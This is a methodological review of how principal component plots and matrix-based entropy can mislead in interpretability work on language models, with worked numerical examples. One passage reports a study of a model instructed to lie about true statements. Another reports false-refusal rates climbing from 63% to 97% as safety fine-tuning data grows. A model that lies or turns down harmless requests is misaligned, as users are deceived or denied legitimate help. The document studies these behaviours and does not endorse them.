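The first component maps (2,1) and (1,2) to the same value, although the two points are 1.41 apart. Someone who sees only this component can't tell them apart, but a later layer of the model could, because it reads the full vectors. If the model's answer depended only on which coordinate is larger, the second component would contain all the information needed to compute it, despite having only 10% of the variance.

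Adding (10,−10) to all four points shows why centring matters. Centring removes the shift, so the components don't change. Without centring, the squared singular values are 802 for the direction (1,−1) and 18 for (1,1). The first direction then accounts for 98% of the total because it points towards the mean, even though the points vary least along it.

### One basis per layer or one for all

Fitting a new basis, or set of principal components, at each layer gives the best possible summary of that layer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this for the last token of a prompt. It injects one of 100 concepts into a model's activations at one of ten positions, then plots the resulting 1,000 points for each layer, coloured by position.

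Such plots can show at which layer the points separate by position, but not where a cluster moves between layers, because each plot has its own axes. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, so a plot can flip from one layer to the next even though the vectors have barely changed.

Using one basis for all layers makes positions comparable across layers, but it fits some layers poorly. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) fits a basis to a sample of 8,000 tokens across thirteen layers of a model whose token vectors have 768 coordinates. Because vectors grow longer with depth, it first scales each layer's set of vectors to the same overall size. Sixteen components then explain 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at layer 0, compared with 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output. A plot in this basis would therefore hide most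 of the differences between tokens at layer 0.

Neighbouring layers are easier to compare. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) computes the principal components at each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat and correlates the inputs' coordinates with those at nearby layers. A high correlation means that the inputs keep their relative positions along a component, even if its direction changes somewhat. The correlation stays close to 1 throughout the network for the first component alone, but drops sharply at layers 4 and 12 for the top three together. A shared basis is therefore safer for a stretch of layers without such a drop than for the whole network.

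### Which vectors, and at what length

Fitting the components on all tokens, rather than only the last token of each prompt, lets differences between token types shape them and includes the very long vectors at the first position. A plot that mixes attention and feed-forward outputs may mainly show which type of block produced each point. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted the outputs of individual blocks in GPT-2 and LLaMA models and found that the two types separate clearly at intermediate layers.

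Without scaling, the longest vectors dominate the principal components, because a vector's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its distance from the mean. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this effect but discards any information in their lengths. Dividing each column by its standard deviation instead gives every coordinate equal weight. *A Power Method for Computing Singular Value Decomposition* (2024) describes this option alongside plain centring. In the earlier example of a coordinate multiplied by 100, standardizing the columns would restore the even split between the two directions.

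*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much layer and scale matter. It uses 65,705 vectors from Pythia-160M, a small twelve-layer model, run on 88 articles, and computes separate principal components for each layer.

| Vectors from | First component, trained | Second component, trained | First component, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
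| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 1.2% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11, the last | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

The final normalization rescales each vector, and the first component's share falls from 64% to 6%. The same model's output can therefore look extremely compressed or hardly compressed, depending on whether the share is measured before or after normalization. In the untrained models, the share stays near 4% or 5% throughout, so the high shares come from training. The likely cause is massive activations, which the next section discusses.

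### Drawing a path across layers

To draw a path, a researcher follows one token position through the model. The vector after each layer $\ell$ becomes a point in the plane, always with the same mean $\mu$ and the same two components, and lines connect the points in order:

$$z^\ell = (x^\ell - \mu)\,V_{1:2}, \qquad \ell = 0, 1, \dots, L$$

*Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) fits two principal components to the last layer's vectors and projects all earlier layers onto them. For the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is", the tokens' paths in Llama-3 70B, MPT 30B and NeoX 20B run outward in different directions. This is partly because the components are chosen to maximize the spread of the final vectors, which are the ends of the paths. The paths start near one another partly because early vectors are short.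 In most of the models studied, vector length grew roughly exponentially with depth.

Distances in the plot are never larger than the true distances, but they can be much smaller. The squared true distance equals the squared distance in the plot plus the squared distance along all the components left out. Two paths that cross in the plot may therefore never come near each other in the full space. A long step late in the path may also reflect the vectors growing longer more than a change in their direction.

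Angles are less reliable: the vectors (1,0,3) and (1,0,−3) point the same way in a plot of their first two coordinates, but the angle between them is 143 degrees. The plot's origin is also the mean of the data rather than the zero vector, so angles measured from it would not match the cosine similarity of the raw vectors even if the plot contained every dimension. A curved path can look straight if its bends lie outside the plane, although a straight path stays straight under projection.

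To measure straightness, Aubry and colleagues therefore used the full space. They rescaled every step of a path to length 1, giving a new path $\tilde{x}$, and divided the number of steps by the distance between its ends:

$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{L}{\lVert \tilde{x}^L - \tilde{x}^0 \rVert_2}$$

A perfectly straight path has a line-shape score (LSS) of 1. Over 1,200 prompts, the average was 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for untrained ones. In a model with 32 layers, steps all at right angles to one another would score about 5.7. A score of 4.25 indicates that the steps share some common direction, but the path is far from the straight line that a plot may suggest.

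*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) plots paths for three Llama models and finds smooth curves with the points in order of depth. One model's curve may be a rotated version of another's, but the rotation has no meaning because the orientation of the axes is arbitrary. The smoothness is unsurprising because each layer adds an update to the existing vector, so points from neighbouring layers tend to lie close together.

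### Do later layers need fewer components?

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's representation in Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 short Wikipedia texts. They recorded it before the attention block and before the feed-forward block in each of the 32 layers, which gave 64 points per text and 64,000 rows in total. They centred the rows without normalising their lengths and fitted one principal component basis to all of them. Later layers needed fewer components than early layers to explain the same amount of variance.

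The shared basis may account for part of this difference. The activations grow larger in later layers, so those layers contribute more to the pooled variance, and can contribute about 100 times as much as early layers if their vectors are ten times as long. The leading components then fit the late layers best, so those layers appear to need fewer components even if their variance is no more concentrated than that of early layers.

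Using a separate basis for each layer avoids this problem. With such a basis in Pythia-160M, the first component's share of the variance peaks at layer 4 and is much lower at layers 10 and 11, so variance doesn't always become more concentrated in later layers. This result doesn't contradict Fernando and Guitchounts's, because the Pythia matrix includes many positions from each article, while they used only the last position.

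Fernando and Guitchounts also intervened on the model using the plane of the first two components. They chose a grid of points in the plane, converted each point $z$ back into a full vector with $x = zV_{1:2}^\top + \mu$, and substituted it for the model's vector at one layer. The new vector has the average value in every direction outside the plane, so substituting it removes all information about the prompt that two coordinates cannot represent.

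The path tended to return towards its original course after substitutions at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after substitutions at layer 0. The deviations were even larger after substitutions at layer 31, where hardly any computation remains to correct them. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the returns as attractor-like and locate them in the lower layers, although the results at layer 0 fit this description poorly. They tested a single prompt and acknowledge that such large changes may not show how the model responds to subtler ones.

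### Thirty components and the tasks they support

Lee and Vijayan (2026) applied PCA to token vectors from six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*. The models completed prompts with five solved examples, on tasks such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. Lee and Vijayan collected the vectors of all tokens at all layers, scaled each to length 1 and centred the columns. Although the vectors had thousands of coordinates, 30 components explained 40% to 90% of the variance, depending on the model and task.

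The variance is strongly concentrated, and a few very long vectors cannot have caused this, because every vector has the same length before centring. However, the prompts are highly uniform and repeat the same question and answer markers, so some of the variance probably reflects token type. Ordinary text might need more components.

Lee and Vijayan point out that a large share of variance does not guarantee that a model uses the components. They therefore tested whether the components relate to the tasks. For each layer and component, they predicted the coordinate $a$ of the answer word from the coordinates $q$ of the query word and $s$ of the separator token:

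$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma$$

The quality of the fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in $a$ that the prediction captures. Averaged over the three best fits for each model and task, $R^2$ ranged from .65 to .99. With the answers shuffled, the best fits reached only .01 or .02. But shuffling also separates each answer from the words next to it, so a component that merely tracked position in the prompt could pass this test without encoding anything about antonyms or capitals.

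An intervention on four of the models provides better evidence. It changed the last token's vector in five middle layers, either along the three components with the best fits or, by the same amount, along the three with the worst. In Pythia-12B, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-J-6B, changes along the best-fitting components altered the answer in 96% to 100% of trials, compared with 1% to 25% for the worst-fitting ones. In Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 72% and 0% for capitals but only 9% and 6% for matching products to companies.

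All these directions come from the same 30 high-variance components, so a model can depend heavily on some of them for a task and much less on others. The ones it depends on most can't be identified from explained variance alone.

### True-false directions that turn

Plots of several layers can also show how the relation between groups of vectors changes with depth. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about true and false statements, instructing it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each condition and layer, they computed a factuality direction between the average vectors for true and false statements.

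Once the true and false statements have separated, the honest and lying directions are roughly parallel. From about layer 9, the angle between them grows past 90 degrees until they are nearly opposite. Principal component plots show this change, but Yang and colleagues measured all the angles in the full space, so the result does not depend on which plane they plotted.

Their rotation score is the largest drop in the cosine between the two directions from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second. It ranges from 0 to 2. They compared it with the scores from 10,000 random reassignments of the true and false labels.

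| Task | Average rotation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 1.447 | below .0001 |
| Describing a scene from another person's viewpoint | 1.402 | below .0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.162 | .632 |
| Hallucination, as a control | .881 | .0003 |

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so an average drop of 1.447 means that the later cosine averages −.45 or lower, equivalent to an angle of at least 117 degrees. The result for agreement with a wrong opinion is much weaker. Random labels gave a rotation at least as large about 63% of the time, because the score uses the largest drop, which is well above zero even for meaningless directions. Yang and colleagues still count this task among those that show rotation. The hallucination control also passes the significance test, despite its lower score, so a significant result alone does not show that a model deliberately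 reversed its answer.

The reversal may occur because the model prepares its output word in late layers. When it lies, it answers "False" to true statements and "True" to false ones, so a direction that tracks the upcoming answer would flip relative to the honest condition.

Yang and colleagues tested the link between rotation and behaviour by replacing the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with average outputs from lying runs. As they replaced more of the most influential heads, up to 30, both the answers and the rotation moved towards those of the lying runs. Replacing random heads had almost no effect on either. In their introduction, they refer to a causal link between rotation and behaviour, but in discussing this experiment they write that it does not directly establish an effect of rotation on behaviour, and suggest that the two have a common cause.

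They drew the paths of individual prompts along three directions with known meanings instead of principal components. These directions separate true from false statements, honest from lying runs, and successful from failed lies. The paths of failed lies stayed close to those of successful lies on the honest–lying axis, but close to those of honest answers on the success–failure axis. A classifier that used the coordinates from all layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, where chance is 33%, and with 77% accuracy on instructions it had not seen in training. Principal components might not separate these outcomes, since PCA selects directions by variance and ignores the labels.

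## When principal component plots mislead

Because PCA ranks directions by variance alone, a plot of the leading components can leave out information that later layers use. It can also show curves or clusters caused by a few extreme values, the projection itself, or the way PCA treats any slowly changing sequence. Researchers can check for each of these errors using stored vectors or a few extra runs of the model.

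### Variance and use

Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, measured how much of the variance in the activations a classifier needs. They studied ResNet-18, an eight-block image network trained to sort small pictures into ten classes, which labels 92.5% of test pictures correctly. For each block, they standardized the activations, projected them onto the first $d$ principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the result. One takes a vote among the ten nearest training examples, another picks the class with the nearest average, and the third, a support vector machine, separates the classes with flat boundaries. For each classifier, they looked for the smallest $d$ that gave 90% of its best accuracy at that block.

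In the second half of the network, the components the classifiers needed held only 20% to 40% of the variance. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for the classifiers. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance, but in these blocks that would retain much that the classifiers do not need.

The low-variance components still contained some useful information. In the first four blocks, the nearest-neighbour classifier did best with about 100 components and got worse with more, while the support vector machine kept improving up to the full width. The number of useful components therefore depends on the classifier. All three classifiers are also separate from the network, so their accuracy shows what can be read from the activations rather than what the later blocks use.

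Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, ran a more direct test on a small network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. They set all but the first $k$ principal components of a layer's activations to zero, converted the result back to the original coordinates and ran the rest of the network. Repeating this for different values of $k$ shows how the prediction error falls as $k$ increases. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. The network gives every token equal attention, so it is very different from a language model, but the procedure works for any network.

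In the four-point example from the previous section, a model that had to decide which coordinate is larger would fail using only the first component but would always be right using only the second.

A researcher should therefore also run the reverse test, which removes the first $k$ components and keeps the rest. If accuracy stays high in both tests, the two sets of components probably carry overlapping information. If it drops in both, the model may need both sets, or the altered vectors may be unlike any that it normally processes.

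### Outlier coordinates and outlier tokens

The first component explains at least as much variance as any single coordinate, because each coordinate axis is one of the directions that PCA can choose. For example, if vectors have 768 coordinates, one with a variance of 900 and the others with a variance of 1 each, the high-variance coordinate accounts for 900/1,667, or 54%, of the total variance. The first component therefore explains at least 54%, whatever the other 767 coordinates contain.

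Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found coordinates of this kind in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and called them rogue dimensions. They studied cosine similarity rather than PCA. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could measure each coordinate's contribution. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for about 99% of the average similarity between random tokens.

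A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity just by having a large constant value, which PCA removes when it centres the data. Timkey and van Schijndel's test of variation is therefore more relevant to PCA plots. They removed the most influential coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the original variation between token pairs the new values explained.

| Model and layer | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
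|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Word2vec, one fixed vector per word | 99.8% | 99.3% |

After subtracting the mean, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still dominated cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because those coordinates had exceptionally high variance. Centring alone would not stop these coordinates from dominating PCA in those layers either.

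These coordinates depend strongly on whether a token comes first or is a full stop, so a plot may show two clean clusters that differ only in position or punctuation.

One outlying token can dominate the first component, just as one coordinate can. Suppose 99 of a prompt's 100 tokens lie at a distance of 1 from their mean, and the last lies at a distance of 50 from it. The separation between the last token and the rest contributes 2,475 of the total sum of squares of 2,574, so the first component explains at least 96% of the variance and mostly distinguishes that token from the others.

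High variance was again a poor guide to whether the model uses a coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, and removing the ones that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predicted words. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. They tested only the last four layers, where little computation remains, so such coordinates could matter more in earlier layers.

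They also compared ways of correcting for the outliers, judging each against human ratings of word similarity. Dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation gave the most consistent improvement. Removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing values with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less. After correction, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers or better, whereas with the raw vectors word meaning had seemed to fade towards the output.

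Two reruns of a PCA can show why the first component explains so much of the variance. If its share falls sharply when the opening token and the full stops are left out, those few tokens were responsible. If it falls sharply only when all tokens are kept and the coordinates are standardized, the cause is more likely a few coordinates that vary widely across ordinary tokens.

### A shared basis with an uneven fit

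In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Alexandre Quemy follows average vectors through Pythia-160M instead of individual ones. For example, at each layer he averages the vectors at every position where the next word is "dog". Repeating this for other tokens gives 25,268 paths, one per vocabulary token, each with thirteen points.

His 16-component basis keeps 82.7% of the variance pooled across layers but little of layer 0's, which the pooled figure doesn't show. If all thirteen layers had equal weight, a basis that kept 88% of the variance in twelve layers and 12% in the other would still average 82%.

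The uneven fit also distorts how a cloud appears to change between layers. Its spread in the plot is its true spread times the square root of the share of variance that the basis keeps. That factor is .35 at layer 0, where the basis keeps 12%, and .89 in the middle of the network, where it keeps 79%. A cloud that stayed the same size would therefore appear to grow about 2.6 times, which a reader could easily mistake for a real expansion.

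The control is to report, for every layer, both the share of variance that the shared basis keeps and the share that the layer's own best 16 components would keep. If the second share is much higher, the shared basis fits that layer poorly. If both are low, the layer's variance is spread over too many directions for any 16 components to summarize well.

### Curvature created by the projection

Projection keeps straight paths straight, but it can make a linear rule look nonlinear. Suppose every point in a cloud has the form $(x, x^2)$, and a layer moves each point along the first axis by the value of its second coordinate. This rule is linear in two dimensions, but in a plot that shows only $x$, a point at 1 moves by 1, a point at 2 by 4 and a point at 3 by 9, so the rule looks quadratic. The apparent curvature comes from the shape of the cloud, in which the hidden coordinate is the square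 of the visible one.

This matters for Quemy's main question, whether each layer moves token vectors by an affine rule (multiplying by a matrix and adding a fixed offset). Using 16 principal components, he fitted an affine map and a quadratic map to the twelve steps between layers and tested both on held-out tokens. The quadratic map predicted every step better.

To find out how much of this advantage came from the projection, he built an artificial flow that is affine in all 768 coordinates. He fitted an affine map to each transition at full width and applied it to the real vectors. He then added the prediction error of a randomly chosen other token as noise and repeated the comparison in 16 components. He also repeated the construction on a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors.

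| Flow | Transitions where the quadratic map wins | Median gain in explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 of 12 | .083 |
| Affine at full width, real cloud | 12 of 12 | .074 |
| Affine at full width, Gaussian cloud | 0 of 12 | −.002 |

The artificial flow is affine at full width, yet in the 16-component view it reproduces nearly 90% of the quadratic map's advantage. In a Gaussian cloud, the best prediction of a hidden coordinate from the visible ones is linear, so an affine flow would still look affine after projection. Most of the curvature in the 16-component view therefore comes from the bent shape of the real cloud.

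Quemy then measured the nonlinearity at full width. For the average paths, about 3% of the step is non-affine. For 64,000 individual vectors, the median is 17%, with a range of 2% to 25% across transitions. The gap probably arises because averaging over contexts removes much of what a layer does in response to a particular context. Quemy scaled up both estimates because the fitted network detected only 55% to 62% of a known nonlinear term he had planted in the data.

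Projection can create apparent rotation too. Between 4% and 45% of the predictable movement in 16 principal components circulates, meaning it cannot come from vectors moving downhill on any fixed landscape. An artificial flow with a symmetric matrix, which cannot circulate before projection, still showed 1% to 23% circulation in the same number of components. Much of the measured rotation could be real, but rotation in a principal component plot is weak evidence by itself. Quemy's projection controls used only Pythia-160M, so the balance between real and artificial curvature may differ in larger models.

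### Smooth curves from random steps

Connecting the points of successive layers often produces a smooth arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that completely random movement produces one as well. Their random walk adds an independent step with a mean of zero at each time:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another. The dot product of two positions then depends almost entirely on when the walk reached them, whichever directions the steps took. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the matrix of these dot products has cosine waves as its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues

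$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so the share of the variance that component $k$ explains is

$$r_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first principal component of a high-dimensional random walk explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. In a walk of $n$ steps, the coordinate on component $k$ at time $t$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)/k$. If $c$ is the cosine for the first component, the cosine for the second is $2c^2-1$, so plotting the first two components gives a parabola with the points in order of time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formula closely.

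Even when a walk takes almost every step in a new direction, a two-dimensional principal component plot shows 76% of the variance as a clean arc. Language models have enough layers for this effect to appear. For 32 steps of equal length at exact right angles to each other, the first two components account for 60.9% and 15.3% of the variance.

If the steps of a long walk have a constant average direction, the first component aligns with that direction and the others resemble those of a walk without drift. The first component may then reflect a real trend even though the bends in the path do not.

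PCA tends to extract wave-like components from any data that change smoothly over time or space, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on work on brain recordings. Different datasets can share the same components, so a familiar shape in the plot doesn't identify the process that produced it.

### How much of FlowLens this explains

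FlowLens, the method in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, collects the last token's representation at every layer for many prompts, fits one basis to all of them and keeps three components. The paper's main text does not compare the resulting smooth, layer-ordered curves with a random walk or an untrained model.

The random-walk result describes a single path, while FlowLens pools many paths. If every prompt took its own independent random steps, no direction would stand out in the pooled data, and the clouds for different layers would lie around the same centre. An ordered curve therefore indicates that the prompts share much of their movement. This fits Quemy's measurements, in which a shift common to all tokens made up a median of 76% of the squared length of the steps in his average paths. If the Llama models in the FlowLens study behave similarly,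 the curves mostly show the path of the average prompt, and the random-walk result applies to that single path.

The growth of the vectors rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the layers add random steps of equal length. The FlowLens paper reports that the average length rises roughly exponentially, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. Random steps of equal length would bring it to about 169 after one layer, while steady exponential growth would bring it to about 10.7. The paper attributes its measurements to Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, so they probably come from a larger model.

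A random walk whose steps grow with depth remains possible. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated walks with exponentially shrinking steps and got curves much like those of real training runs. PCA ignores the order of the rows, so a walk with growing steps traces the same curve as one with shrinking steps, but in reverse.

The growth in length also doesn't show whether the updates are coordinated. A vector could grow by 16% per layer from an update 16% of its length in the same direction, or from one 59% of its length at right angles. Better evidence comes from Aubry and colleagues, whose line-shape scores, measured at full width, show that paths are straighter in trained models than in untrained ones. The random-walk result can explain the smoothness and layer order in FlowLens, but not this difference between trained and untrained models.

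The paper's main application is to false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. As the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data rose from 0 to 100%, false refusals rose from 63% to 97%, with some dips. Over the same range, the cosine between each model's third principal component and that of the model trained without safety data fell from 1.0 to .75. A random-walk artefact would affect all these models alike, so it doesn't easily explain the change. Ordinary variation between training runs is also an unlikely cause, because in a separate comparison with a common basis, models trained on general data had cosines above .98, while the model trained only on safety data had a cosine of .84.

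*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* attributes false refusals to variance concentrating in a few components and introduces a training loss to prevent it. With this loss, the score on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from .51 to .86. But the loss is the negative of the share of variance in the leading components, so minimizing it increases the concentration. Unless the formula is a misprint, the improvement is evidence against the paper's explanation.

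### Null models for a projection

A null model is an artificial dataset that lacks the structure in question but is otherwise as similar as possible to the real data. The right null model depends on what the plot appears to show.

| Apparent finding | Null model | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| A few components explain most of the variance | Shuffle each coordinate separately across tokens | The values in each coordinate, including outliers |
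| Layers lie along a smooth path | Replace each update with a random one of the same length | The number of layers and the size of each step |
| Groups separate | Shuffle the group labels | The vectors and the group sizes |
| The flow bends or rotates | Use a flow without that property at full width | The shape of the real cloud |
| Training produced the structure | Run the same architecture with random weights | The architecture and the prompts |

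A permutation test repeats a shuffle many times. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated neurons, used 10,000 permutations. Its p-value was the fraction of permutations in which a component explained more variance than in the real data. Parallel analysis similarly compares each component's variance with that in random data of the same size. Course notes from the University of Michigan's SOCR list it as one way to choose the number of components.

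Shuffling is the wrong null model for a path because it breaks the link between neighbouring layers, so any smooth sequence will pass the test, including a random walk. The random updates in the table avoid this. For pooled prompts, the artificial data should also keep the movement the prompts share, for instance by giving every prompt the same random step at each layer plus a smaller one of its own.

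A pattern across layers is evidence about training only if the researcher has also measured the untrained network, because some patterns exist before training. Harley and colleagues cite earlier work on image networks in which the number of components needed for 90% of the variance followed the same pattern across layers before and after training. But in Pythia-160M, the first component's high shares of the variance appeared only after training.

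When a test finds no effect, the researcher also needs to try it on data known to contain the effect. Quemy tested whether layers push tokens towards denser regions of the cloud. The steps pointed that way for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% when he paired each step with another token's density direction. His method might have been too weak to detect the effect, so he simulated points that do move towards denser regions, and the method detected the movement for every point. But when he added the same shift to every simulated point, as large as the common shift in the real model, the measured alignment fell from .90 to .42. Subtracting the average step restored it to .90. With the same correction, the real steps still showed no alignment.

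## Matrix-based entropy and the drop in middle layers

Matrix-based entropy turns a list of shares like those from PCA into a single number for each layer. In many language models, this number falls steeply in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Researchers disagree about whether the fall means that these layers compress the text or only reflects one very long vector.

### Entropy, effective rank and anisotropy

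Let $X$ be a within-prompt matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$. The share of direction $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The denominator equals the sum of the squared lengths of all rows. These are the shares that PCA uses, except that the usual definition of matrix-based entropy does not centre the matrix first. The entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j \log p_j$$

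Matrix-based entropy is zero when one direction accounts for the entire total and reaches its maximum, $\log r$, when all $r$ directions have equal shares. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Dividing by $\log r$ gives the normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

Effective rank is $e^{H}$, the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy. Anisotropy is $p_1$, the largest share. The four points in the earlier PCA example have shares of .90 and .10. Their entropy is .33 nats, their normalized entropy is .47, their effective rank is 1.4 and their anisotropy is .90.

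In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compute the same entropy from the dot products between tokens. They divide the matrix of these products, $XX^\top$, by its trace and take the eigenvalues, which are the shares $p_j$. Their definition covers a family of entropies with an adjustable parameter, and the formula above is the limit as that parameter approaches 1. Some definitions of effective rank use the singular values instead of their squares, which gives weak directions more influence. Because of these differences, two papers can report different values for the same matrix.

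### The drop and the bottleneck interpretation

Skean, Arefin and colleagues reported the middle-layer drop in *Layer by Layer* (2025). They interpreted it using information bottleneck theory, which describes learning as a trade-off between compressing the input and preserving what is needed for prediction. On this view, the middle layers discard irrelevant detail and keep the useful structure. According to a summary by Rizwan and colleagues, Skean and colleagues argue that representations are strongest where entropy is low.

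Matrix-based entropy depends only on how the squared length is distributed over directions. That distribution can become very uneven without any loss of information, as with the stretched cloud of points in the first section, so a layer can have low entropy without having discarded anything, contrary to what this interpretation requires.

### How one long row lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, a team that includes two of Skean's co-authors, trace the drop to massive activations at the BOS token. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector $x_0$ and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all other rows. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and row $i$. The alignment of the other rows with BOS is

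$$a = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

It is 0 if every other row is orthogonal to $x_0$, and 1 if they all lie along it. The theorem states that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + aR$$

The largest squared singular value is the maximum, over all directions, of the sum of the rows' squared projections onto that direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, the BOS row contributes $M$ and the other rows together contribute $aR$, so the largest squared singular value is at least $M + aR$.

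With $c = M/R$, dividing by the total $M + R$ gives a lower bound on the anisotropy:

$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{c+a}{c+1}$$

For a given $p_1$, the entropy is highest when the remaining directions have equal shares. This leads to an upper bound:

$$H(X) \le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1)$$

The bound holds when $p$ is at least $1/r$, which is true whenever the BOS row is massive. The bound approaches zero as $c$ grows. The result applies to any matrix with one row of very large norm, regardless of what the model computes.

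Take 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. The BOS vector has 99% of the total squared length, and the other 99 vectors have equal shares of the rest, which makes the BOS vector 99 times as long as each of them. The entropy is

$$-.99\ln .99-.01\ln\frac{.01}{99}\approx .10 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum entropy for 100 tokens is 4.61, so the normalized entropy is .02. The effective rank is 1.1, or 19.9 if we use singular values instead of their squares. The entropy equals its upper bound of .10 because the other 99 directions have equal shares.

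Deleting the BOS row raises the entropy to 4.60 nats, the maximum for 99 tokens, without changing the other vectors. The BOS vector is the same for every prompt, so its length carries no information about the text. The drop in entropy in this example therefore involves no loss of information.

Centring the matrix would not prevent the drop, since the first direction would still hold 99% of the total. A longer prompt would make the drop smaller. If the BOS vector stayed 99 times as long as the others but the prompt grew to 1,000 tokens, the BOS share would fall to 91% and the normalized entropy would rise from .02 to .14. Comparisons between datasets should therefore use prompts of similar length.

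### Are the other tokens compressed?

Once the BOS row dominates, the entropy hardly depends on the other tokens. The table compares four matrices of 100 tokens.

| Tokens | Entropy (nats) | Effective rank | Entropy without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths, all at right angles | 4.61 | 100 | 4.60 |
| BOS with 99%, all at right angles | .10 | 1.1 | 4.60 |
| BOS with 99%, all others parallel to each other and at right angles to BOS | .06 | 1.1 | 0 |
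| Equal lengths, all parallel | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The content tokens are as spread out as possible in the second matrix and all point the same way in the third, yet the total entropies of the two matrices differ by only 0.05 nats. This difference is about 1% of the possible range and would be almost invisible in a plot of entropy by layer.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report the entropy without the BOS row, even in their appendix. They do find that $aR$ stays small compared with $M$ in the compressed layers, so the length of the BOS vector determines $\sigma_1$. But $R$ is tiny compared with $M$ in those layers, so $aR$ would be small even if every content token pointed in the same direction. Their upper bound closely matches the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, but the table shows that entropy this low provides little information about the other rows.

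A direct test would be to delete the BOS row and any other row with a massive activation, then recompute the entropy. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first full stop also has a massive activation and could dominate if only the BOS row were deleted.

Another option is to scale every row to the same length, which is closer to what the model's blocks receive after normalization. In the worked example, the entropy of the normalized matrix would be 4.61 nats, the maximum. The final normalization in Pythia-160M has a similar effect, but it comes after the last layer, so it doesn't show how concentrated content tokens are in the middle layers.

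### Six models and an ablation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, to see how the drop relates to massive activations and attention sinks. The models were Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. At each layer, they recorded the normalized entropy, the length of the BOS vector and the sink rate. The sink rate is the share of heads in which the attention weight on BOS, averaged over positions, is at least 0.3.

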